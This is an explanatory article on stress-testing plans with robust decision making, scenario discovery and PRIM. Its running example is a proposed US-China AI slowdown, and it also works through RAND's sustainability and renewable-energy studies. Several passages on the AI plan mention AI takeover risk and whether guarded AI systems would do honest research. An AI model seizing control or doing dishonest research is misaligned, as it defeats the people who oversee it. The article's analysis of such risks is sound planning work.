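# Stress-testing partly achieved AI plans with robust decision making, scenario discovery and info-gap analysis

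## What it means to stress-test a plan that may only partly succeed

Stress-testing a plan means working out what it would deliver under conditions worse than its designers had in mind. Engineers stress-test bridges, regulators stress-test banks, and policy analysts stress-test plans for water supply, energy and flood defence, mostly with computer models. In robust decision making, analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures. In scenario discovery, they search the results for a short description of where the plan fails. In info-gap analysis, they measure how wrong the best estimate can be before the results become unacceptable. Plans for the arrival of advanced AI are well suited to stress-testing because most of them depend on things that no single government or company controls and that could easily happen only in part.

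One such plan, called Plan A, appeared in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters. It recommends that the United States and China jointly slow AI development so that superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would take control of the supply of AI chips, track down the chips already in use and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability, pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human minds, and use those systems, under guard, to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

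A good deal has to hold for this to work:

- Both governments sign, and the agreement lasts about a decade.
- Inspectors find nearly all the chips. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5%, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at a runaway pace.
- Monitoring equipment, which would take a year or two to get ready, shows reliably what the inspected chips are doing.
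- Chips and algorithms do not improve so fast that someone can train a dangerous AI on a university's hardware.
- The guarded systems do honest and useful research, and its results carry over to superintelligence.

People tend to ask whether a plan like this works if everything holds, and how likely that is. On the first question, a co-author of the plan puts the chance of a great future at 95% if the world carries out the ten-year plan well, against 20% with no slowdown (*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*). On the second, its authors give Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo.

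Neither number covers an agreement that ends in year six, or inspectors who find 90% of the chips. Yet such shortfalls are a large part of what the authors expect, and one of them puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years at about 50%. A made-up example shows how much this omission can matter. Suppose a sturdy plan and a brittle plan each have a 10% chance of full success, and each deliver 95 points of benefit when they succeed. The plans would look identical on the two usual questions. But if the sturdy plan still delivers 50 points when it falls short, and the brittle one only 10, their expected benefits are 54.5 and 18.5 points.

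### Degradation curves

A degradation curve shows the plan's benefit on the vertical axis and the shortfall on the horizontal axis, starting from zero at the left. Suppose the assumption in doubt is the length of the agreement, and each year yields some usable safety research. Ten years then give the full benefit, eight years about four fifths, and five years about half, so the line slopes steadily down to the right. This is called graceful degradation, and it means that a negotiator who can get only six years should accept them.

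Now suppose that danger also builds up while the agreement lasts. Under Plan A, software progress pauses around 2030 but the world keeps building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would speed up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. At that rate, an explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. The curve for this case starts just as high, since an agreement that lasts to the end delivers aligned AI before anyone uses the extra computing power for an intelligence explosion. A little way to the right, the curve reaches a cliff edge and plunges, possibly below zero, where the world would have done better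 with no agreement at all. How far it drops is debatable, because nine years of safety research would still be useful after a collapse in year nine.

Coverage can also fall short by degrees. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a stricter halt than Plan A, potentially lasting decades, and estimate how much time incomplete versions would gain. If the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. On those figures, most of the benefit comes from including the last holdouts.

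Real agreements can be far from that end. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, back the Paris Call for AI safety and security of November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA complains that the text is too weak. The Paris Call does not attempt a halt, but a halt with the same membership would gain very little time.

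Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives the endpoints of another rough curve. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. But political will, time and effort all decrease together along his scale, so we can't tell from his estimates which shortfall raises the risk.

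### Starting from the plan instead of the forecast

Policy analysts have traditionally used models to settle on a best estimate of the future, then chosen the option that does best in it. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a brief from the American research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) recommend working backward from a proposed strategy, testing it under many sets of assumptions to find the futures in which it fails. Using models this way, to trace what follows from assumptions rather than to forecast, is called exploratory modelling.

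One of the brief's examples shows that the difference can reverse a conclusion. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Nobody could predict how much a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners after an attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that it would pay them nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts varied compensation from nothing to 100% of uninsured losses, along with 16 other factors, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions. Zero compensation, which the two agencies had assumed, was almost the only level at which the guarantee cost taxpayers money.

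The backward approach is most useful under deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. One such uncertainty is whether better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion or a shortage of computing power would stop it. Forethought points out that the verdict on Plan A depends heavily on the answer. Someone who thinks that an explosion is coming anyway, and that it is 99% likely to kill everyone, loses little if a failed agreement makes it a hundred times faster. But someone who expects computing power to be the bottleneck, and puts the risk of extinction at 10%, should worry that the plan's new data centres would make possible an explosion that would not otherwise happen. More debate may not resolve the disagreement. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes a forecasting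 tournament in which superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction) and subject experts argued for months without converging on the questions that mattered for AI risk.

### Taking inventory: XLRM

Before analysts can run a plan through many futures, they need to know what goes into the model. In robust decision making they sort the contents under four letters, XLRM. For Plan A the inventory might look like this:

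| | What it covers | Entries for Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | What the planners do not control | How long the agreement lasts; what share of chips stays hidden; how fast chips and algorithms improve; whether software alone can drive an intelligence explosion |
| L: levers | What the planners can choose | The capability ceiling and when to raise it; how many data centres to build, and where; how much research to make public |
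| R: relationships | How uncertainties and levers together produce results, usually in the form of a computer model | How computing power affects the speed of an explosion; how soon a secret project could overtake; how much alignment research the guarded systems complete |
| M: measures | The yardsticks of success | The chance of an AI takeover; years of delay; relevant safety research completed |

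One complete set of values for everything under X is a future, and all the futures that the analysts try make up the ensemble.

The length of the agreement is hard to classify in this scheme. Governments choose the term they write into a treaty, which makes it a lever, but they do not choose when the treaty collapses. Partial achievement often takes this form, with planners setting a lever and achieving only a fraction of what they set, so a model needs to include both the planned value and the achieved one.

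The measure of success also needs to be chosen with care. Years of delay are easy to count, but the Plan A co-author calls them an imperfect proxy and argues that five well-used years could cut the risk of takeover more than ten years paused at a low level of capability. The same co-author's estimate of the chance of a great future falls from 95% to 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relies on crude limits on computing power with no exemption for safety research, a drop that a curve tracking only years of delay would not show.

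### Regret and the satisficing threshold

Suppose a government can choose between two strategies. "Build" follows Plan A in letting computing power grow and using it for safety research. "Cap" holds computing power down, which means less research but also less tinder. The scores below are invented. Zero means no better than having no agreement, and 100 means the best result anyone could hope for.

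| | Agreement lasts ten years | Agreement collapses after three |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 90 (regret 0) | 10 (regret 35) |
| Cap | 60 (regret 30) | 45 (regret 0) |

Regret is the best available strategy's result in a given future minus the result of the strategy chosen. If the agreement lasts, Build is best with 90, so a government that chose Cap forgoes 30 points. If it collapses, a government that chose Build forgoes 35. Anyone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will therefore narrowly prefer Cap. The weakness of regret is that it compares the options only with one another, so they all have low regret in a future where every option leads to disaster.

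A satisficing threshold is the level of benefit that counts as good enough. If the threshold is 40, Cap passes in both futures and Build passes in one. If it is 70, Build still passes in one, but Cap passes in neither. Either strategy can therefore rank as more robust, meaning better able to do acceptably across many futures, depending on how the analysts measure robustness and where they set the threshold.

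The table can also be used to calculate how likely the agreement must be to last for Build to have the higher expected score. If *p* is the chance that it lasts, Build scores higher only when 90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) exceeds 60*p* + 45(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 54%. The Plan A team estimates the chance of a slowdown holding up over ten years at about 50%. The closeness of these two figures means nothing here because the scores are invented, but a real government could easily find its choice depending on a few points of probability that nobody can defend.

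### Load-bearing assumptions and their warning signs

An older RAND method needs no computer model. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) for the US Army, whose plans had to survive the end of the Cold War. Planners take an existing plan, list its assumptions, and pick out those whose failure would force a major change. Dewar calls these assumptions load-bearing in a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. The planners then ask which of them could be overturned by a plausible event within the plan's lifetime.

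An assumption is load-bearing only if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies and spent heavily on preparing to do so, but this assumption wasn't load-bearing because the Army would have operated in much the same way without them. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because their failure would have threatened the whole concept. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions under the Army's future doctrine, eight of them unstated. Looking back over a sample of the 23, they judged that arguably only the unstated ones were important.

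For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that warn of failure. They add shaping actions to support the assumption and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. Plan A already contains a hedge. It places new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, each within easy reach of the other power, so that neither country could keep its extra computing power if the agreement collapsed. This hedge has load-bearing assumptions of its own, and Forethought doubts that it would work. Detecting a violation could take days, which would be too slow, and the country that caught the other cheating would have to accept losing its own data centres as well.

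The practice treats each assumption as either holding or failing, with nothing in between. In the Army exercise, each of the four imagined worlds came from a single broken assumption. Planners working this way could learn that Plan A depends on finding the chips, but not whether finding 95% of them is enough, or whether 95% is enough only if the agreement also lasts.

### Four questions for any stress test

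For a plan that may come true only in part, a stress test is worth judging on these points:

1. Did the analysts vary the assumptions by degree, or only switch them on and off?
2. Did they vary them together, or one at a time?
3. Did they describe the region of failure in terms that a decision-maker could recognise and watch for?
4. Did they compare the plan with a fallback?

RAND's work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, does well on all four. Lempert and colleagues describe how analysts tested the agency's 2005 plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's own success in meeting its recycling and groundwater goals. The analysts counted the plan as failing when its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 cases. This is 60% of the combinations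 tested, but it is not a 60% chance of failure because the count doesn't show how likely those combinations are.

The plan failed only when three of the six uncertain factors combined: rainfall fell by 10% or more, the share of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. Testing the factors one at a time would have found no failures. The analysts then tested a fallback that kept the same early investments but had the agency check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too wide. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra early spending on recycling and water storage, which cut them to 25.

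## The RAND sustainability study that set out robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) were the first to apply the method behind the Inland Empire work in full to long-term policy. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, they asked what governments could do in the near term to secure both economic growth and a healthy environment over the whole twenty-first century. They recommended no policy because their model was too crude to support one. They wanted to give a worked example of how to choose a course of action when nobody can predict where it will lead. Their account is a good place to learn the method because it includes the approaches that didn't work.

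### Two uses for a model

Steven Bankes, one of the three, had laid the groundwork a decade earlier in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), which distinguished two ways of using a computer model. In consolidative modelling, people who understand a system well combine what they know into a single model and use it as a substitute for the real system, as engineers do when they simulate a new aircraft. Exploratory modelling is for systems that are less well understood. Modellers have to guess at some parts of such a system, so one run shows only how the world would behave if the guesses were right. They therefore change the guesses over many runs to see which conclusions still hold.

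The two uses call for different models. A forecasting model fails when its forecasts are wrong. Lempert and colleagues count an exploratory model as a failure if it cannot produce a future that someone in the debate finds plausible, and they would rather include a few impossible futures than miss an important one. They therefore rejected International Futures, a respected simulation covering 162 countries. It was built on the assumption that markets would keep working throughout the century, so it could never produce the institutional collapse that some environmentalists feared, whatever policy the analysts tested. A model of an AI agreement in which inspectors always find every chip would have the same defect.

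### Wonderland

The team chose a much simpler model called Wonderland, which Herbert and Leeves had published in 1998, and adapted it. Their version has two regions: the North, meaning the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and the South, meaning everywhere else. The yearly pollution of each region is a product of three numbers:

pollution = population × output per person × pollution per unit of output

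The last number shrinks as technology becomes cleaner, and the decoupling rate is how fast it shrinks. If the population is steady, pollution falls when decoupling is faster than growth in output per person, and rises when it is slower. Much of the disagreement between environmental optimists and pessimists is about which will be faster.

The environment can absorb pollution up to a limit that nobody can know in advance. Beyond that limit, its carrying capacity, a rough index of how much human activity it can support, starts to fall, slowly at first and then fast. This can slow economic growth and raise death rates. Governments can speed up decoupling by taxing pollution, but the tax slows growth somewhat and takes years to have its full effect.

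The model also includes future governments. Today's policy stays in force until people notice that carrying capacity is falling. Governments then learn the true state of their world and choose whatever policy suits their preferences. How soon people notice and what the governments care about are among the model's 43 uncertain inputs. Others include the North's rate of economic growth (from 0 to 4% a year), its decoupling rate (from −1 to 5%) and the level of pollution the environment can tolerate (from zero to ten times the current level).

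People in the sustainability debate also disagree about what a good century would look like, so the team scored every run on four measures. Two track income and length of life, one for the North alone and one for the world. The other two add the state of the environment. Each measure gives an average yearly rate of improvement, with later years counting for less. On the world measure without the environment, the actual twentieth century scores 2.1%, its second half 3.0%, and the 1930s and 1940s less than 1%. One percentage point of regret is therefore large, roughly the difference between the actual twentieth century and a hundred years of depression and world war.

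### Where the fixed strategies failed

The first strategies added a set amount to the decoupling rate and did not adjust it later. The North and the South could each get an addition of 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points, which made 16 combinations. Stay the Course added nothing, Slight Speed-Up added one point in both regions, and Crash Effort added two in the North and four in the South.

To compare them, the team drew maps with economic growth on one axis and decoupling on the other. Each map covered a grid of 121 futures, with the other inputs held at middling values. In every future the computer ran all 16 strategies and calculated the regret of the one under test. Colours ran from green, for no regret, to red, for relative regret (regret as a share of the best score) above 2%. Such a map extends the idea of a degradation curve from one assumption to two, showing how far either or both can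 slip before the strategy goes wrong.

Slight Speed-Up had only mild regret in almost all futures when measured by Northern income and lifespan. On the world measure that includes the environment, it had high regret wherever growth outpaced decoupling, and it was hardly better than doing nothing. Crash Effort did well in many of those futures, but it had high regret in the ones where the problem would largely have been solved without it. Each of the 16 strategies failed badly on at least one measure across a wide range of futures.

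A more conventional test against a few scenarios would have missed this and made Slight Speed-Up look robust. The Global Scenario Group, an international group of researchers, had written three well-known families of scenarios for the century. In one, today's institutions muddle through, in another they break down, and in the last a change in values leads to a gentler kind of growth. The RAND team reproduced one scenario of each kind in Wonderland and found that Slight Speed-Up had little or no regret in any of them, on any measure. It even turned the breakdown scenario into something close to muddling through.

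But the stories were close together on the map, with growth between 1.2 and 1.8% a year and decoupling between about 1 and 1.5%. A slight change in the assumptions behind the breakdown scenario moved it into the red area. Written scenarios with very different storylines can still test a plan under nearly the same conditions.

### A goal that can give way

No fixed amount of effort suited every future, so the team next tried strategies that set a goal and adjusted the effort each year to reach it. The strictest, called No Increase, required decoupling to match economic growth in both regions by 2010. On the original map, it did much better than the fixed strategies.

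The team then had the computer start from 500 random points among the possible inputs and move step by step towards futures where No Increase had higher regret. After discarding futures with implausible populations, the team had 665 left. In the worst of them, the Southern economy could grow by 7.5% a year and the environment could withstand more than eight times the current pollution, but cleaner technology cost the South several times what such measures had cost in the past. No Increase still made the South pay for protection it did not need, and the South's economy collapsed. The strategy scored −7%, while the best alternative, which set no goal for the South, scored 6%, giving a regret of 13 points. This future is extreme, but it follows the familiar argument, believed by many people in the debate, that strict environmental rules can keep poor countries poor.

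The next strategy, Safety Valve, kept the same goal but limited spending on it to 1% of GDP a year in each region, and loosened the goal if the cost went above that limit. A government could do this by selling unlimited pollution permits at a fixed maximum price, so that nobody has to pay more than that price to cut emissions. Safety Valve is in effect a plan for partial achievement, because its designers decide beforehand how much shortfall to accept and what will trigger it. Under No Increase, a government must, regardless of the damage, reach the goal in full.

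Safety Valve performed much like No Increase over most of the original map, and far better in the corner with fast growth and slow decoupling. To test it more widely, the team sampled 5,000 combinations of inputs, spread evenly over their ranges, and kept the 2,278 that gave believable populations. Safety Valve's regret exceeded 2 points in 51 of these, or about 2%.

In the worst of the 51 futures, growth is fast, clean technology is expensive, and people's health is very sensitive to environmental damage. The spending limit restricts the South to mild efforts, so pollution keeps rising and waves of epidemics follow. The model's future governments place no value on health, so they do nothing in response. Safety Valve scores −10%, and even the best strategy scores −2%, by holding to a modest goal at ruinous expense. The team found this future perverse and thought participants in a real exercise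 might reject it, but noted that perverse things sometimes happen.

A statistical analysis of the runs showed that No Increase's regret came mainly from economic uncertainties, such as growth rates and the cost of cleaner technology, while Safety Valve's came mainly from the fragility of the environment and the values and abilities of future governments. Making the goal flexible had replaced one set of critical assumptions with another. The economic factors may be easier for today's governments to influence, so a planner who trusts them to do so, but distrusts their successors, could reasonably prefer the stricter goal despite its worse results on the maps.

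### The loop

The study went round the same sequence of steps three times, once for each kind of strategy:

1. **Frame the decision.** The people involved set out their goals, options and uncertainties, in this case under the XLRM headings. A panel of RAND experts stood in for the real parties.
2. **Run the strategies over many futures.** The computer records how each one performs in each future.
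3. **Find the vulnerabilities.** Analysts look for the conditions in which a promising strategy fails. The 2003 team used maps, searches and statistics; later teams have mostly used algorithms that describe the failures as boxes.
4. **Compare the trade-offs.** The parties see what they would give up, and in which futures, by choosing one strategy over another.
5. **Revise the strategy.** Someone thinks of a change that might repair the failure, and the process returns to step 2, or to step 1 if the model cannot represent the change.

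People and computers divide the work. The computer produced the future in which No Increase ruined the South, and the researchers thought of a spending limit when they saw why. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls this back-and-forth "deliberation with analysis", and Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the method in much the same way.

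The loop has no stopping rule. The 2003 team stopped with known failures unrepaired, because a fourth round would have needed options that Wonderland could not represent, such as better public health or research to make clean technology cheaper. The team did ask its panel for surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. The panel suggested a technological leap that doubles the decoupling rate from 2030, an epidemic that doubles death rates for twenty years, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and does not care about the environment. On the maps, none of these did Safety Valve much harm. The team acknowledged that this was weak evidence of robustness, since the panel had little time and was limited to surprises that the model could handle with small changes. Participants with a stake in the outcome would probably have tried harder to break the strategy.

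### Robust by which measure?

Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and by several criteria. Analysts commonly use three measures to judge a strategy from thousands of results: its worst score in any future, its largest regret in any future, and the share of futures in which it reaches a satisficing threshold. The Inland Empire analysts in effect used the third.

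Each measure can favor a different strategy. In the invented example below, an AI agreement lasts ten, eight, six or three years, and each strategy has a differently shaped degradation curve. The best result on each measure is in bold.

| Strategy | 10 years | 8 years | 6 years | 3 years | Worst score | Largest regret | Futures scoring 60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | **35** | 55 | 0 of 4 |
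| Sloping | 90 | 55 | 45 | 20 | 20 | **20** | 1 of 4 |
| Cliff edge | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 35 | **3 of 4** |

Each strategy comes first on one measure. A planner who goes by the worst score will choose Flat, but that score doesn't show that the choice gives up 55 points if the agreement lasts. Sloping comes first on largest regret. Cliff edge comes first on the share of futures because a score of 0 counts as the same kind of failure as a score of 59. With a threshold of 20 instead of 60, Cliff edge would fall from first place to last. The share is a poor guide on its own for a plan that is likely to be only partly carried out, because it doesn't show how far the plan's score falls below the threshold.

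The same conflict appears in the 2003 results. When the team compared five strategies over 5,000 sampled futures, No Increase had the lowest maximum regret. Yet Safety Valve had lower regret in most futures, and No Increase had high regret in many more futures than doing nothing did. In the worst cases that the team described in detail, No Increase had the higher regret, at 13 points compared with 8 for Safety Valve. Maximum regret depends on a single future, so it can change a good deal with the futures that the computer samples. It seems sensible to report more than one measure and to examine a plan closely when the measures rank it differently.

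### Hidden probabilities

Robust decision making is meant to let people begin an analysis without first agreeing on probabilities. One can object that the analysis still contains them implicitly. Someone has to choose how wide a range to give each input and how to spread the test points over it. When analysts then count failures or average regret, those choices affect how much weight each future gets. Spreading the points evenly gives them equal weight, which is also a claim about likelihood if the count will influence a decision.

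The RAND team conceded much of this. They noted that their comparison over 5,000 futures implicitly treated them all as equally important, and that they had chosen high and low values arbitrarily where they had no ready data. The abstract of *Validation of exploratory modeling*, another RAND publication, describes choosing a finite sample from infinitely many possible cases as the central problem of the approach. Because researchers cannot validate the model itself, it proposes that they defend their range of models, their sampling method and their reasoning from results to conclusions.

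Spreading futures evenly over an input's range gives different results depending on how the input is expressed. In Wonderland, the team expressed the South's economic growth as the year in which its income per person would catch up with the North's, anywhere from 2050 to 2400. With an even spread over those years, the South catches up before 2100 in about 14% of the futures. The same range can be expressed as the yearly rate at which the South gains on the North, from about 0.5 to 4%, and with an even spread over those rates the share is about 58%. Neither spread is more neutral than the other. The choice could matter here because the South catches up in 2059 in the worst future for No Increase and in 2087 in the worst future for Safety Valve, and an even spread over years places few futures that early.

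The objection doesn't apply to some of the method's conclusions. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a strategy works in every plausible future, however many other futures the analysts ran. Uneven sampling might cause them to miss a counterexample, but it doesn't weaken one they find. The finding that No Increase could ruin the South was a conclusion of this kind.

Choosing between strategies that each fail somewhere is harder, and for this the team had a different reply. They left probabilities until the end and asked how likely the bad futures would have to be before a decision-maker should switch. They first looked for the strategy that did best on average in the 51 futures where Safety Valve failed. This turned out to be one with looser goals, enforced at any cost. They then calculated the expected regret of both strategies with the formula

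expected regret = (2,227 × *S* + *φ* × 51 × *F*) / (2,227 + *φ* × 51)

Here *S* is a strategy's average regret in the 2,227 futures where Safety Valve succeeds, and *F* is its average regret in the 51 where Safety Valve fails. The odds *φ* are the probability of a single failing future divided by that of a single successful one. Safety Valve has the lower expected regret until *φ* reaches nearly 10, so the team concluded that decision-makers should keep it unless they think a failing future is about ten times as likely as any of the others.

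This improves on asking experts for probabilities on 43 inputs, because people who disagree about growth, technology and the environment need to settle only whether one number is above or below a threshold. But a threshold of ten can seem harder to reach than it is. If 51 futures are each ten times as likely as each of the rest, their combined probability is 510 in 2,737, or about 19%. Someone who sees a one in four chance of a world with costly clean technology and a fragile environment might think tenfold odds far-fetched and keep Safety Valve, even though their estimate is above the 19% at which switching becomes the better choice.

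The odds are also subject to the sampling problem. Suppose wider ranges had produced 102 failures among the 2,278 futures instead of 51, with the same average regrets. The switching point would fall from odds of about ten to about five, even though the strategies had not changed. The total chance at the switching point would still be about 19%, so analysts who use this reply would do better to report the total chance.

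Even the total depends on some choices. The averages *S* and *F* treat all futures within each group as equally likely, and the line between success and failure at 2 points of regret is a judgment. The team noted that analysts could use other distributions within the groups, or give different kinds of failure their own odds, but people would then have to debate more than one number. Futures outside the chosen ranges still have no weight. Changes to the model also affect the result. When the team allowed the technological leap to happen at any time in the century, Safety Valve failed in 61 of 2,264 futures, a different strategy became the best alternative, and the switching odds fell to about five. In total probability, the threshold dropped from about 19% to 12%.

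The usefulness of the reply depends on where people's estimates fall relative to the threshold. If some people put the chance of the bad futures at 1% and others at 5%, they can all accept Safety Valve without settling their disagreement. If their estimates range from 10% to 30%, they know which question divides them but are no closer to a decision. A government facing the invented choice between Build and Cap would be in this second position.

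## The renewable-energy study and the search for failure conditions

The 2003 team counted 51 futures in which Safety Valve failed but had only a rough statistical account of what those futures had in common. Scenario discovery aims to describe such futures in terms a government could recognise. Analysts label each run of the model a success or a failure, and an algorithm searches for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share. The idea appeared in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007). Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert developed it in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), which examined a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025.

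### A target that depended on unproven technology

The cost of the proposal was very uncertain. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that it would add $68 billion to a baseline of $496 billion in spending on motor fuel. But *Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions* (Lempert, 2008) pointed out that it is very hard to estimate what a technology will cost before anyone sells it. *Impacts on U.S. Energy Expenditures* (Toman, Griffin and Lempert, 2008) concluded that the country could reach 25% cheaply only if renewable technology and the production of biomass (plant matter for making fuel or power) improved a great deal.

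Bryant and Lempert varied nine assumptions in the simulation model behind that report, including the supply of cheap biomass, the cost of making biofuel and how far drivers would cut back as fuel prices rose. They simulated the policy in 882 futures chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each assumption's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once, so even a modest number of runs covers each range evenly.

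A run counted as a failure if its economic cost exceeded the threshold for what was acceptable. Of the 882 runs, 89 failed, almost exactly the most expensive tenth.

### Peeling away the successes

To find what the 89 had in common, the analysts used the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It looks for a box, meaning a range on each of a few factors with no limits on the rest. Two fractions measure the quality of a box:

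density = failures in the box / all runs in the box

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

High density makes the box a reliable warning of failure, and high coverage means few failures fall outside it. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, adds a third criterion, interpretability, which gets worse with every extra box or restricted factor. Improving one of the three usually means giving up some of another.

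Ten invented runs are enough to follow the procedure by hand. Each run has a biomass price in dollars per ton and a supply in millions of tons.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 95 | 105 | 115 | 125 | 140 | 155 | 165 | 175 | 185 | 195 |
| Supply | 650 | 520 | 600 | 850 | 950 | 500 | 900 | 700 | 980 | 750 |
| Fails? | no | **yes** | no | no | no | **yes** | no | **yes** | no | **yes** |

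PRIM starts with a box around all ten runs. It then compares four possible cuts, each removing a thin slice, here two runs, from the top or bottom of one factor. Cutting the two runs with the largest supply (5 and 9) leaves four failures among eight runs, or 50%. The other three cuts would each remove at least one failure and so leave a lower share of failures, so PRIM makes this one and repeats the process on the remaining eight runs.

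| Step | Runs left | Failures left | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4 | 40% | 100% |
| Cut the two largest supplies (5, 9) | 8 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Cut the next two largest (4, 7) | 6 | 4 | 67% | 100% |
| Cut the two lowest prices (1, 2) | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Cut the next two lowest (3, 6) | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Put run 6 back | 3 | 3 | 100% | 75% |

The last cut was too thick and removed a failure along with a success. PRIM has a second stage, called pasting, that extends the edges of the box again wherever this helps, and here it recovers run 6. The resulting box covers prices of at least $155 and supplies of at most 750 million tons. With real data, a slice is typically 5 or 10% of the remaining runs. Such thin slices make the method patient, since no single bad cut does much harm.

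PRIM keeps every box it generates, and the analyst chooses one from a plot of their coverage against their density, which shows the trade-off between the two. An analyst who mainly wants to avoid missing a failure might choose the box from the second cut, which contains all four and restricts only supply. The analyst then tests whether each restriction is worth keeping, sets aside the runs in the chosen box and searches the rest for another box. In this example the only failure left would be run 2, which is not enough to establish a pattern.

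Choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures works well when every factor is a number on a scale, but badly for a factor such as whether a law passes, because PRIM can then remove only a whole category, which may be half the data. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, tested a rule suggested by Friedman and Fisher that divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed. On 20,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 mixed factors, this rule found boxes with better density and coverage. It made no practical difference on the renewable-energy data, where all nine factors are continuous.

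### What made the policy too expensive

*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the widely used EMA Workbench software package, reruns the search on Bryant and Lempert's data. The numbers here come from the tutorial and differ slightly from the published ones because the two programs handle details such as ties differently.

PRIM continued peeling until it had a box of 45 runs, all of them failures. This box was not much use as a description, since it missed half the failures and restricted six factors. An earlier box on the curve held 87 runs, 67 of them failures, and restricted four. One of the four restrictions, on the cost of making biofuel, excluded only the cheapest 8% or so of the range. A test of how easily such a restriction could arise by chance gave odds of about 16% for it, and less than one in 100,000 for each of the other three. Dropping it brought in eight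 more runs, only one of them a failure, and left this box:

| Factor | Range tested | Range in the failure box |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass (million tons) | 450 to 1,000 | below 756 |
| Backstop price of biomass ($ per ton) | 90 to 200 | above 150 |
| Elasticity of demand for transport fuel | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.42 to −0.2 |
| Biofuel production cost ($ per unit) | 67 to 134 | any |
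| Biofuel yield (gallons per ton) | 80 to 100 | any |
| Electricity co-product (kWh per gallon) | 0 to 2 | any |
| Elasticity of oil supply | 0.2 to 0.6 | any |
| Shift in oil supply curve | −10% to +10% | any |
| Feedstock supply distribution | 0 to 1 | any |

The backstop price is what additional biomass costs once the cheap supply runs out. At an elasticity of −0.2, a 10% rise in the price of fuel cuts demand by about 2%, and at −0.8 it cuts demand by about 8%. So the policy usually becomes too expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, additional biomass is expensive, and drivers buy almost as much fuel when its price rises.

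The box contains 95 runs, of which 68 fail, so its density is 68/95, or 72%. There are 89 failures in total, so its coverage is 68/89, or 76%. Outside the box, 21 of 787 runs fail, or less than 3%. A second search found no acceptable candidate among these 21 failures. The best scored 0.35, below the required minimum of 0.8.

These three conditions were not obvious beforehand. A team choosing scenarios by discussion could easily have built one around the cost of making biofuel, which seems a natural concern. The 72%, like the failure counts in the sustainability study, is a share of the runs tested, not a probability.

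### Trees instead of boxes

The main alternative to PRIM is CART, an algorithm that builds a classification tree. It splits the runs in two at the factor and value that best separate failures from successes, then splits each part again, until the parts are too small or too uniform to divide. Every run ends up in some box, and the analyst makes no choices along the way.

On the renewable-energy data, EMA Workbench's tree had eight boxes. Two of them held 74 of the 89 failures (83% coverage), but their combined density was only 57%. The tree never used the supply of biomass. Two reasonable algorithms can thus produce different descriptions of the same failures. A factor that appears in both, as the backstop price and the elasticity of demand do here, deserves more trust than one that appears in only one.

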